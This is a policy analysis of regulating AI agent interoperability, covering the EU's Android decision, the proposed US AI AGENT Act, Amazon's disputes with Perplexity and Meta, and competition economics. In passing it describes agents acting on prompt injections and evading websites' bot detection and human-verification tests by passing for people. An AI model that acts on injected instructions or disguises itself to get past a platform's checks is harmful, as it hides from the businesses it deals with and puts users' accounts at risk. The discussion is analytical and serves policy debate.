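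Besides writing a new definition, lawmakers would have to say what an agent must do for outsiders. For messaging, they could write a short list of functions that nearly everyone recognises. A messaging service only has to deliver the text, so a regulator can check compliance by sending one. The airline's agent would also have to act on the request it receives. Because the airline could accept every message and still reject every booking, the law would have to name the required tasks, such as searching, booking or refunding, which differ between an airline, a bank and a hospital.

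Article 7 also has a convenient security standard, which is the level of security the gatekeeper already provides. End-to-end encryption has a definite meaning, and experts can check whether a connection preserves it. Encryption would protect users of agents much less. It can keep outsiders from reading the traveller's request on its way to the booking agent, but the booking agent has to read the request to act on it. Meta has warned that it can't control what happens to a message at the other end, which is a residual risk in messaging but the main risk for users of agents.

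A fraudulent WhatsApp message does harm only if someone believes it. People do believe such messages and suffer serious losses, but they can also hesitate or ring a friend to check. An agent may act on a prompt injection within seconds, using whatever access its user has granted. WhatsApp's spam defences are therefore a poor guide to what agents would need. Blessing and Anderson call user reporting the most effective form of moderation at scale, and it works because the recipient notices that something is wrong. The traveller never sees the messages between agent A and the booking agent, so she can't report them, and an agent that has been tricked is unlikely to report it for her.

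The right to opt in is weaker too. On WhatsApp, both people choose to allow third-party chats and can see whom they are talking to. The traveller chose only agent A, so one general consent at the start would cover companies she has never heard of.

The precedent carries over best for identity. A signed token like the one WhatsApp requires could fill a gap in A2A by showing the airline that the request comes from a particular traveller's agent. It would not show what she had agreed to buy, a question that hardly arises when she only wants to send a text.

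Landis and colleagues divide the security objections that companies raise against such duties into engineering problems, where two closed systems don't connect and someone has to build a secure link, and vetting problems, where the link exists and the company has to decide whom to trust with it. They class messaging as an engineering problem. Agents have engineering problems too, prompt injection above all, but A2A and MCP already supply the link, so many disputes would be about vetting. Those are harder for a regulator to settle because, as Landis and colleagues argue, purely technical reasoning generally can't show that security requires a particular form of vetting. The answer depends on what risks the company already accepts from others. An integrity exception copied from Article 7 would leave the regulator to decide whether the airline really distrusts provider B or just wants to sell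 its own hotel rooms.

The low take-up in messaging is weak evidence of how many companies would use a duty on agents. Messaging apps are substitutes for one another, and people who want to reach someone on WhatsApp can install it alongside the app they prefer, as many do. A personal assistant and a booking agent complement each other, and provider B can earn money from every trip it books. BEREC's main explanation for the lack of take-up in the first 20 months, that there was no business model, would therefore not apply. A duty on agents could attract far more than two companies in its first two years, which would give attackers more reason to take an interest.

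## Two mandates for agents: the EU's Android decision and the US AI AGENT Act

Two mandates deal with agents directly, and neither copies Article 7. The European Commission's Android decision covers device access and already binds Google. The AI AGENT Act, a bill with one sponsor, covers platform access.

### Eleven Android features

Google has had to comply with Article 6(7) of the DMA since March 2024, but the article names no particular features. The Commission can list what a gatekeeper must do through "specification proceedings". It opened proceedings on Android on January 27, 2026, sent Google draft measures in April, and adopted the final decision on July 16, within its six-month limit. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the proceedings don't assess whether the company has complied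 and can't lead to a fine, but the resulting measures are legally binding.

About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device. Google's assistant, Gemini, had almost exclusive use of the functions that let an assistant do more than an ordinary app. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the decision, lists 11 features that Google must now share:

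| Group | Feature | What an outside assistant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | The user can open it from anywhere on the phone |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Its own wake word, even with the screen off |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | One route to the data that apps store on the phone and agree to share |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Screen contents, location and similar signals, and a place to show unprompted suggestions |
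| Context | Ambient data | A live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Set tasks inside other apps, such as "send a message" |
| Actions | Screen automation | The ability to operate an app as a person would, in the background |
| Actions | System integration | Control of settings such as brightness and Bluetooth |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Google's own models on the phone, with equal performance |
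| Resources | On-device model implementation | The ability to run its own models on the phone |
| Resources | Background execution | The ability to keep working while the user does something else |

Equal access to invocation means Google can't reserve the home-button press for its own search tool or the wake word for "Hey Google". The traveller could call agent A by name while driving. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis of the decision, treats this group of features as the most important for competition, because users rarely use an assistant that is harder to reach than Gemini.

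Outside assistants get the same contextual data as Gemini, under the same consent rules. In one of the Commission's examples, applied to the Lisbon trip, the traveller's partner messages her to ask for her flight number, and the assistant finds it in her email and displays it without being asked.

The action features take two forms, structured integration and screen automation. Structured integration uses functions that an app's developer has written for assistants and chosen to make available. Google must offer such functions for eight of its own apps, including Gmail and Calendar, so agent A could read about Wednesday's dinner and move it. Screen automation doesn't need these functions, because the assistant opens the airline's app in a separate virtual window and operates it by imitating a user. The Commission mentions the user's consent to this but not the airline's. However, if Google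 lets apps block Gemini's screen automation, the same block could presumably apply to other assistants.

The resources group covers computing power. Google must let outside companies' agents run in the background. Otherwise, agent A might stop looking for flights when the traveller locks her phone. Google must also let outside companies run their own models under the same hardware conditions as its own, and use the models built into Android, including Gemini Nano. The duty doesn't cover Google's larger models, which run in its data centres.

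### Equal to what Gemini gets

Google has to provide all this for free on every Android device, including those from other manufacturers. Rivals' access must be as effective as Google's own. Google can't add settings or warnings that make a rival harder to use, or reserve the access for the user's default assistant. It also has to supply documentation and let developers test the features before release. Phone makers don't have to add hardware, such as the chip for always-on listening, to phones that lack it.

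The duty also covers future improvements to the 11 features. If Google lets Gemini do something new through screen automation, rivals must get the same ability at the same time. A new feature outside those 11 would fall only under the general wording of Article 6(7), and the Commission might have to specify the details again.

Equal treatment ties the powers of outside assistants to those of Gemini. Google could bar all assistants, including Gemini, from operating banking apps. But if it accepts a risk for Gemini, whose code it controls, it generally has to accept the same risk for assistants whose code it has never seen. For five of the features, however, the decision lets Google require certification first.

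The final measures are looser than the April draft, which listed 13 features. The Commission dropped one that would have let any app contribute proactive suggestions. Wolters Kluwer counts the other 12 as surviving, one under a new name, while the Commission counts 11. The counts differ because of a feature for getting information out of Google's own services, part of which now seems to be covered by structured integration.

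The draft was also more prescriptive than the final text about how Google should comply. For wake words, it would have required Google to create or open a programming interface through which developers could register the sound of their own phrase. The final text requires only that developers have "the ability" to register it. Wolters Kluwer objects that a regulator can test a documented interface from outside, whereas proving equal results means comparing how Gemini and its rivals behave. This is a real drawback, especially since Google now has to submit fewer reports in publishable form. But a decision that prescribed interfaces in detail could be out of date before it took effect; A2A's developer guides, for example, lasted about a year.

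### Deadlines and the appeal

Google must put the measures into Android 18, the next major release, by August 1, 2027. One measure, letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, can wait until Android 19, with a deadline of August 1, 2028. Until then, someone who uses one assistant for work and another at home may have to choose which one can listen for its wake word. The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027.

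On September 28, 2026, Google and its parent company Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the Commission's decision (Case T-639/26). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, still listed the decision as under appeal at the start of December. The case doesn't suspend the decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

Google appealed on the same grounds against a second decision of July 16, which requires it to share search data with competing search engines. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* lists those grounds as weaker privacy safeguards and security risks for European users. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports a more specific argument about search, that rivals might receive people's queries without proper anonymisation. That argument doesn't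 apply well to Android, where the data goes to an assistant that the user has installed and allowed to see it. The security argument applies better, since a user can consent to an assistant without knowing how easily an attacker could take it over.

### Assistants as beneficiaries and as gatekeepers

So far the DMA has treated AI assistants as products that need access and has required nothing of them in return. The Android decision gives them access to phone features, and the search decision makes chatbots with a search function eligible for Google's data. The Commission has designated Android, Google Search and Chrome, among others, as core platform services, but not Gemini.

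The Commission could designate an assistant under the DMA's "virtual assistant" category without new legislation, but it had still not designated any after reviewing the DMA in April 2026.

Designation would matter because Article 6(7) covers features controlled through a virtual assistant, not only an operating system. Suppose the Commission designated a company's AI agent as a virtual assistant, and that agent sent every flight search to the company's own booking agent. A rival provider could argue that receiving those searches is a feature of the assistant, and that it should receive them on equal terms. No assistant has been designated, so this reading is untested. It would require interpreting "feature" broadly, but it may be the most direct way to get something like agent-to-agent interoperability under the existing DMA.

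For now, the duties apply to Android, so they probably don't cover advantages Gemini has elsewhere. For instance, if Gemini searches a user's Gmail on Google's servers, it isn't obviously using a feature of the phone.

### A user's right to appoint an agent

The American proposal focuses on the user. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains the worry behind it, which is that recommendation algorithms let platforms control what people see, and agents could let them control what people do. An agent that answers only to its user might reduce that control. Senator Mark Warner's interest in opening up platforms predates AI agents. His office links the bill to the ACCESS Act, which he first introduced in 2019 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

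Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending in committee and likely to change. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it.

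Under the June draft, every user of a large online platform could appoint one or more "custodial user agents". Such an agent is software that the user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform for her, within limits she can see and revoke. The definition doesn't require AI, so a simple program that reorders printer ink would qualify. The agent could manage the user's online interactions, her purchases, the content she posts and her account settings. A person who runs an agent at home for her own use would count as its provider and, like any other provider, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

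A platform is "large" if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. This is much simpler than the DMA's test, which also uses turnover or market value and leads to a formal designation. It is also cruder, because an app that passed the threshold for only one month would have the duty for the next year, even if most of its users had left.

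### Interfaces, equivalence and fees

The platform would have to maintain interfaces through which appointed agents can work, on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms. Davis Wright Tremaine compares this to a separate door for agents. Separate interfaces have a safety advantage, because the platform can tell agents from people and block one agent without locking its user out of her account. But the firm points out that the bill doesn't address agents that take over the user's browser and use the same website people do, as many now do. The bill would leave open whether a platform may block these agents once it has built the separate interfaces.

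A platform that connects its own agent to its service would have to offer competing agents a "functionally equivalent" interface. For example, if a large online shop's own assistant can apply discount codes and arrange returns, competing agents would need a way to do both. People will argue about whether two interfaces are equivalent, much as they will about what counts as "equally effective" access on Android.

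This equivalence rule conflicts with the ceiling in the U.S. Senate draft, under which an agent gets no greater access than its user. Suppose the shop's own assistant can check stock in every warehouse, which customers can't do. Agent A would seem to be entitled to check it too under the equivalence rule, but not under the ceiling. The ceiling would probably prevail, because it governs the whole section. Platforms could then keep the most useful functions for their own agents by never offering them to human users.

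Unlike Google under the Android decision, a platform could sometimes charge for access under the AI AGENT Act. It could set reasonable limits on how often an agent makes requests and charge a fee for requests beyond them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Fees would have to be proportionate to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of the access, and an agent's provider could ask the FTC to review them. Including risk is unusual and seems to let a platform charge more for more dangerous access, although a fee is an odd way to address the risk that an agent might empty someone's account. Agent providers could also charge their own users.

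The draft would also bar a platform from undermining access by redesigning its interface. The platform would have to give notice of changes and publish documentation within 120 days of the Act becoming law. The FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so penalties could be very large for a service with 50 million users.

### What NIST would have to do

The bill would give NIST, the US standards institute, 180 days to identify open protocols that would make popular kinds of online service more accessible to agents. It doesn't name MCP, A2A or any other protocol itself. The protocols would cover messaging, social media, shopping, personal finance and AI, along with ways to prove that a user has appointed an agent and to withdraw the appointment. Where no suitable protocol exists, NIST would have to write a model standard.

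Leaving the choice to NIST avoids fixing one protocol in law, but the June draft's definition of an open protocol is a problem. It covers protocols that govern how large platforms exchange data "with each other", which would better suit a law about linking social networks. The bill is about agents connecting to platforms, and on a literal reading of the definition, MCP might not qualify.

The deadlines are also out of order, because platforms would have to document their interfaces two months before NIST has to say which protocols are suitable. The draft doesn't require platforms to adopt the protocols NIST picks, though the FTC's regulations might. Without that requirement, provider A could again have to write a separate connector for each platform.

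### Would a large chatbot have to admit other agents?

The June draft counts AI services as online providers, so a large chatbot company seems to have a duty to give other companies' agents access to its service.

Its lawyers would have two arguments against the duty. One is that the threshold counts "customers or subscribers", and most people who use a chatbot pay nothing. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, a summary of the draft, puts the figure at 50 million "users", which would include people who don't pay, but the definition doesn't use that word. However, the same argument would exempt social networks, which hardly anyone pays for and which the draft is plainly meant to cover.

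The other argument is that a chatbot isn't an "online platform", a term the draft never defines. This is also weak, since AI is on the list of services that NIST is supposed to make accessible to agents. A chatbot above the threshold would probably have to admit agents.

Suppose the traveller also has an account with a large chatbot and appoints agent A to manage it. Agent A could manage her settings and stored data, and it could also type requests, which is mostly what she does with the account. If she may ask the chatbot to find a late flight to Lisbon, so may agent A, and if the chatbot can act as an agent, one company's agent is now giving work to another's. On most platforms, acting "on the same terms as a user" means clicking through a shop's or a bank's pages, but on a chatbot it comes very close to agent-to-agent interoperability.

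It would be a narrow version, though, because it exists only where the traveller has her own account, and agent A can ask only for what she could ask for herself. It also runs in one direction, since the chatbot must take requests from agent A but needn't send it any. Provider B would like the chatbot to pass on flight searches, but the right to appoint an agent doesn't help it unless it could use the rule on functional equivalence to claim the same connection as the chatbot company's own booking agent. That would be the same argument as the one about virtual assistants under the DMA, and just as uncertain.

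Chatbot companies could fairly complain about cost. A provider with a weak model could use its users' flat-rate subscriptions to a better chatbot to answer their harder questions, then present the answers as its own agent's work. Fees for heavy use would reduce this but not prevent it. Two chatbots above the threshold would each have to admit the other, so each company could at least use the other's chatbot in the same way.

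### The two mandates compared

| | Android decision | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, under appeal | In committee as S. 5051 |
| Who has the duty | Google | Any consumer platform with over 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month |
| Who benefits | Providers of AI services, with a separate process for others | Users, and the registered agents they appoint |
| What it opens | 11 features of a phone's operating system | The user's own account on a platform |
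| Measure of equality | What Google's own services get | What the user can do, and what the platform's own agent can do |
| Price | Free | Fees possible above reasonable usage limits |

The EU decision gives AI assistants live access to a phone's microphone and screen, but it applies only to Google's Android, so iPhone users don't benefit. Apple has the same general duty under Article 6(7), but the Commission's March 2025 decision on iOS features concerned connected physical devices. The US bill would provide less extensive access and would apply to many more companies. It probably wouldn't cover phones, because its examples of online providers don't include operating systems, though the list isn't exhaustive.

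Both small and very large companies can benefit from either mandate without having any obligations under it. Neither mandate bars a technology giant's own agent from using access that the law requires a competitor to provide.

Neither mandate requires agents in general to communicate with one another. Even if both applied to the traveller's trip, provider B could still refuse agent A's first message, and the airline, which may well have fewer than 50 million customers a month, could refuse provider B's.

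## The competition argument, premise by premise

Most people who want to end companies' freedom to refuse one another's agents argue from competition, and their argument has five premises:

1. Agents gain from network effects, meaning that an agent is worth more the more people and businesses it can reach, and from switching costs, meaning that users find it expensive or tedious to leave.
2. Leading firms can shut out rival agents, and they do.
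3. Interoperability removes the advantage this gives them.
4. The market won't supply interoperability unaided.
5. The gain exceeds the cost to investment and innovation.

The conclusion needs all five, so a critic only has to break one.

### Network effects and switching costs

Suppose two companies offer personal assistants, and every airline, hotel and shop works with only one of them. The large provider has 80% of these businesses as partners and the small provider has 20%. Users gain one unit of value for every 10% of these businesses that their assistant works with. The small provider has the better assistant, and its quality is worth 8 units to users, compared with 5 for the large provider's.

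| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Network value, closed | 8 | 2 |
| Network value, connected | 10 | 10 |
| Network value plus quality, closed | 13 | 10 |
| Network value plus quality, connected | 15 | 18 |

In the closed market, users pick the worse assistant because the small provider would need a quality lead of more than 6 units to attract them. Once the two networks connect, any quality lead is enough to do so.

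In a closed market, a large provider's size can also help it grow. Users join it because it reaches more hotels, and hotels sign up because it has more users, until the market "tips" and the small provider has almost nobody left. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) traces this reasoning to economic models from 1985 and 1992, in which firms restrict compatibility to keep their users and raise the cost of entry.

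The example assumes that every partner is worth the same, but a traveller going to Lisbon needs one decent hotel, not all of them. If value grows with the square root of a provider's share, the closed networks are worth about 8.9 and 4.5, and the lead shrinks from 6 units to 4.5. The example also assumes that partners are exclusive, but most hotels would work with both assistants, which economists call multi-homing. If half of each provider's partners also joined the other, the networks would be worth 9 and 6, and if all of them did, the lead would disappear without a mandate.

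*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that network effects are weak in foundation models, the large models on which chatbots and agents run, meaning that one person gains little when another starts using the same model. That's true of a chatbot that answers questions, but the usefulness of an agent that books flights depends on how many airlines will deal with it.

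A provider with many users may also learn more from them. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, worries that Google could use its huge number of interactions to improve Gemini while rivals that lack access to phones fall behind. ICLE replies that data are becoming abundant, and that smaller datasets and synthetic data (software-generated data) reduce a company's need for its own data. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper estimates how much another million users would improve a model.

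Agents lower some switching costs and raise others. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of someone who puts off changing tax preparers because she would have to explain her finances again. An assistant could explain them for her, making it easier to switch preparers. But because the assistant now holds that explanation, it becomes harder for her to switch assistants. Data portability would help with this second problem more than interoperability would.

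The empirical evidence on switching costs comes from older markets and is mixed. Marro and Torr cite a study of online networking that links lower switching costs to more user turnover and stronger competition, and another that disputes that this link holds in general.

The three largest agent companies have a combined share of more than 84%, which fits the premise but would also fit a market in which they had the best models. ICLE points out that OpenAI and Anthropic grew despite competing with incumbents that had far more data. This is good evidence that newcomers could enter the market for chatbots, which people can open in any browser. It's weaker evidence about agents, which need calendars, apps and accounts that other companies control.

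### Foreclosure of agents and by agents

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of a market by denying them something they need to compete. Bostoen and Krämer, whose study had support from Meta, Qualcomm and others, distinguish foreclosure *of* agents from foreclosure *by* agents.

Foreclosure occurs when a company withholds an input or a route to users from an agent that depends on it. The input might be a language model or access to a phone's microphone. A phone maker can cut off a route to users by installing its own agent on every phone and making it the default. The phone maker may want to favour that agent or protect another business that agents threaten, such as search or advertising.

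An agent's provider could foreclose other services once people depend on its assistant and find it hard to leave. It could then send every flight search to its own booking service, or rank that service first. Bostoen and Krämer treat this as the more distant risk. It also calls for a different remedy, because opening the phone to more assistants does not help an airline that the leading assistant never recommends.

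The clearest example of agents being foreclosed is on phones. Scott Morton describes one of Gemini's privileges on Android before the Commission's decision. Android had a central way to read data from a user's apps, but Google limited it to the default assistant, and only one assistant could be the default at a time. A rival therefore couldn't use it alongside Gemini. She calls the overall foreclosure substantial but not absolute, since users could still install a rival assistant as an ordinary app.

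Scott Morton compares this with how Google defended its position in search. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default on Apple's devices. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced that Gemini would support AI on Apple's devices too. She fears this could close the other main route to European phone users, but that remains a suspicion because outsiders know few of the terms. According to press reports, Apple is the one paying in this deal, about $1 billion a year, though Google could offset that through its much larger search payments to Apple.

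### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over agents concerns platform access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

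Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, by continuing to enter Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. Her preliminary injunction would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon and forced Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect and threw it out on August 4.

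The appeal turned on who "accesses" Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how Comet handles a request:

1. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's page as any browser would.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The assistant carries out the instructions in the user's browser.

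Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon and Perplexity probably had not broken the CFAA. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

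This is a narrow victory for agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges limited the holding to access under the hacking laws and to the facts before them. The reasoning depends on Comet running on the shopper's own machine, so an agent that browses from its provider's servers might lose. The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now be able to sue instead.

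The Ninth Circuit turned down a further request from Amazon on September 10. Amazon then shifted to contract law in an amended complaint filed on September 21, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The case is back in the district court, where Judge Chesney's injunction no longer applies.

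Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop saw a pop-up message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta declined, and says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is a commercial objection. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

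These events show that a large platform can and will shut out agents, but it is less clear whether they amount to foreclosure. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). But Amazon is hardly the leading firm in agents, and its targets include companies as large as itself. It seems to be defending its shop from agents in general, which matches the second motive Bostoen and Krämer describe. To show foreclosure, Perplexity would have to establish that a shopping agent can't compete without access to Amazon. That seems plausible for an agent that buys household goods, but much less so for one that books flights.

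### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta, which Amazon has shut out of its store, has restricted other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to exchange automated messages with customers. From January 15, 2026, companies could no longer use the interface to offer a general-purpose chatbot, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about its flights.

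In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026, Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee, but the Commission has since ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to them free of charge until the investigation ends. Both orders are interim measures to prevent lasting harm before the authorities reach a decision, so they don't establish that Meta broke the law.

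Meta argues that chatbots strain systems it built for other purposes, and that people can get chatbots from app stores and the web. The second argument is stronger, because Meta can foreclose rivals only if they need WhatsApp. But Meta competes directly with the companies it excluded, and it controls an app that people already open many times a day. Its case is therefore a more typical example of foreclosure than Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

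Both European authorities acted within months under ordinary competition law. This weakens one common argument for a mandate, that competition cases always come too late. Interim orders can preserve existing access, but they are much less suited to designing a connection that nobody has built, such as an interface through which the airline's agent would accept bookings from strangers.

### What interoperability removes

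In the example, a full connection removes the large provider's lead in network value, while a partial connection removes only some of it. Suppose agents can search the other provider's partners but can't book with them, and this access is worth half as much as full access. The large provider then offers 9 units and the small one 6, so half the lead remains.

A duty that binds only the large provider would give the small provider an advantage. The small provider could reach all the partners and offer 10 units, while the large provider still had only its own 8. The EU's messaging rule is one-sided in this way, which may be reasonable as a way to help newcomers. But a provider that is small in one market may be a giant in another, as Meta is when it sends Muse to shop.

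Even with perfect interoperability, the large provider would keep other advantages, such as its users' histories, its place on the home screen and perhaps a better model. If quality alone decides who wins, the company with the most money to spend on computing may well win everywhere, even in a market open to challengers.

Rothschild and colleagues warn that the few owners of agentic walled gardens could take a large share of the profits and limit what others build. In the open alternative, a "web of agents", any assistant can deal with any business's agent, much as any browser can open any website. Shops and booking sites that now profit from bringing buyers and sellers together would face fierce competition, because an assistant can switch between them with almost no effort.

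An open market could still have a bottleneck. If a hundred booking agents can answer agent A's request for a flight to Lisbon, something has to determine which ones to ask. Rothschild and colleagues expect that a dominant discovery service, such as a directory of agents, would very likely sell places in its rankings. Provider B would then have the right to connect but would get no customers unless it paid.

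*Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) links AI agents and network effects to growing concentration. Marro and Torr cite it for the point that an agent system with enough users gains bargaining power over the businesses it deals with. Suppose agent A served 60% of travellers. It could demand a commission from an airline and threaten to take those travellers elsewhere if the airline refused. The threat would be more credible if a mandate had already connected the agent to every other airline. A mandate that stops businesses from shutting out agents can therefore make it easier for agents to shut out businesses.

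Bostoen and Krämer think the DMA could handle this once the Commission designates the agent as a virtual assistant, because the Act would then bar its provider from ranking its own services first. They would also extend the Act to require Google to share search data with virtual assistants and to prohibit gatekeepers from forcing businesses to integrate with their assistants.

So far the messaging duty doesn't support the premise, because WhatsApp still has the advantage the duty was meant to remove. But only two small apps have connected, so this is a weak test.

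### Agents as universal translators

The numerical example also shows why a leading firm might refuse to connect. Connection raises the large provider's network value from 8 to 10 and the small provider's from 2 to 10. The large provider's users are better off, but the provider loses the lead that kept them from leaving.

The two providers might still reach a deal. If users divide between them in the same proportion as partners, connecting the two would raise the average user's network value from 6.8 units (80% get 8 and 20% get 2) to 10. The small provider could pay the large one out of that gain. Amazon compares Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal with restaurants and airlines that have agreed to take part. Companies in those large markets connect without a mandate. However, a leader that expects to win the whole market may want more than its rival can afford,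 or may refuse at any price.

Marro and Torr think keeping a platform closed will achieve little once AI agents can connect systems themselves. Connecting two systems used to require engineers who understood both, and a company could stay closed by not publishing an interface. Agents can read the documentation of two interfaces and write the code that translates between them. Where no interface exists, they can use the website as a person would. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any computer interaction open to a human.

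The measurements behind this argument are impressive. On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites, the success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. Comet has also shopped on Amazon without Amazon's cooperation.

But WebArena measures what agents can do on websites that don't try to block them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race on sites that do. Websites look for signs of automation, such as a suspicious internet address or requests that come too fast for a person. Agents respond by working inside a browser where the user has already logged in. Websites then add tests that only humans should pass, and developers find ways around those. Marro and Torr themselves mention a defence from the website-security company Cloudflare that leads suspected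 AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense.

Platforms can discourage agents without winning this race, because they control users' accounts. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. A traveller might accept an agent that fails one time in four, but she is less likely to accept one that could get her locked out of the airline account that holds her frequent-flyer miles.

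Translation can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Marro and Torr warn that agents may invent correspondences between fields or leave out important ones, and that a small change to a web page can break a connection. A published interface would give both companies a definition to check the translation against, though it wouldn't prevent every such mistake.

Relying on workarounds also creates a safety problem. An agent that has to pass for a human gives its provider a reason to hide what it is, and the airline can't tell it from a fraudster's bot. Pattison and colleagues propose an exchange in which users may delegate their access to agents, agents identify themselves, and platforms restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, using the least restrictive means. Marro and Torr don't oppose legislation either, but they expect it to be slow and see agents as a way to open platforms in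 the meantime.

Translation removes much of the work of connecting to a platform, but the platform can still refuse. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and whether shoppers want agents at all. If shoppers do, Amazon may come to terms with Meta for fear of losing sales, but a start-up has less to offer Amazon. The market seems likely to produce some interoperability without a mandate, mostly between companies that are already large.

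### Investment and innovation

A duty to share a new function can discourage a company from building it. Suppose a new Android function costs Google 10 units to build and earns it 15 if only Gemini has it, but 8 if every assistant gets it on the same day. Google wouldn't build it under an equal-access rule, so rivals wouldn't get it either. But there are also products that rivals would build only if they could count on access. It is hard to know in advance whether the gain from those products would exceed the loss from functions that never get built.

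Scott Morton expects the net effect on Europe to be positive. A start-up with guaranteed access to European phones has a larger potential market, which raises the expected return on each euro invested and should attract more investors. Europe has much to gain, since its companies receive 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American ones. She contrasts the EU with the US, where an antitrust case could take so long that the market tips before it ends.

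The first half of this is sound, but the conclusion that entrepreneurs will move to Europe doesn't follow. The Android decision opens phones in Europe to assistants from anywhere, so a company in San Francisco gets the same access to European users as one in Paris. The likelier benefit is more choice for European users. Scott Morton also praises the measures for not imposing prices, but they require Google to provide access for free, which sets the price at zero. That may be the right price, but it's the feature most likely to reduce Google's incentive to invest.

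ICLE fears that regulators will act too early. AI technologies and business models are still changing, and rules written now could stop developers from trying different functions and designs. Regulators might also misjudge which companies have lasting power. ICLE accepts that new gatekeepers could become entrenched while regulators wait.

ICLE and Scott Morton disagree less than this suggests. ICLE opposes extending the DMA to new AI companies. It accepts that existing rules can deal with a gatekeeper that builds AI into its phones or search engine, and cites the Android proceedings as an example. Scott Morton is writing about that kind of gatekeeper. ICLE's objections are therefore weak against a duty to provide device access, which falls on a company with an established operating system. They are much stronger against a duty on all agents to accept one another's tasks, because it would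 fall on companies like provider B, which is still working out what its product is.

Neither paper measures an effect on investment. Scott Morton predicts one from the size of the market, and ICLE's evidence that newcomers have attracted enormous funding comes from before any mandate for agents applied. One observed harm is Apple's delay of its new Siri in the EU, which it announced in June 2026 and blamed on the DMA. If the delay lasts, European iPhone users will lack a product that others have. The delay could also be a bargaining tactic, and Scott Morton doubts that Apple will wait long before selling phones with the new Siri to Europeans.

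Better evidence may be available after August 2027, when most of the Android measures have to be in place. Because the measures apply only in the EU, researchers could compare how many people use an assistant other than Gemini on Android phones in Europe and in the US. They could also measure how much later Google's new features reach Europe, if they come at all.

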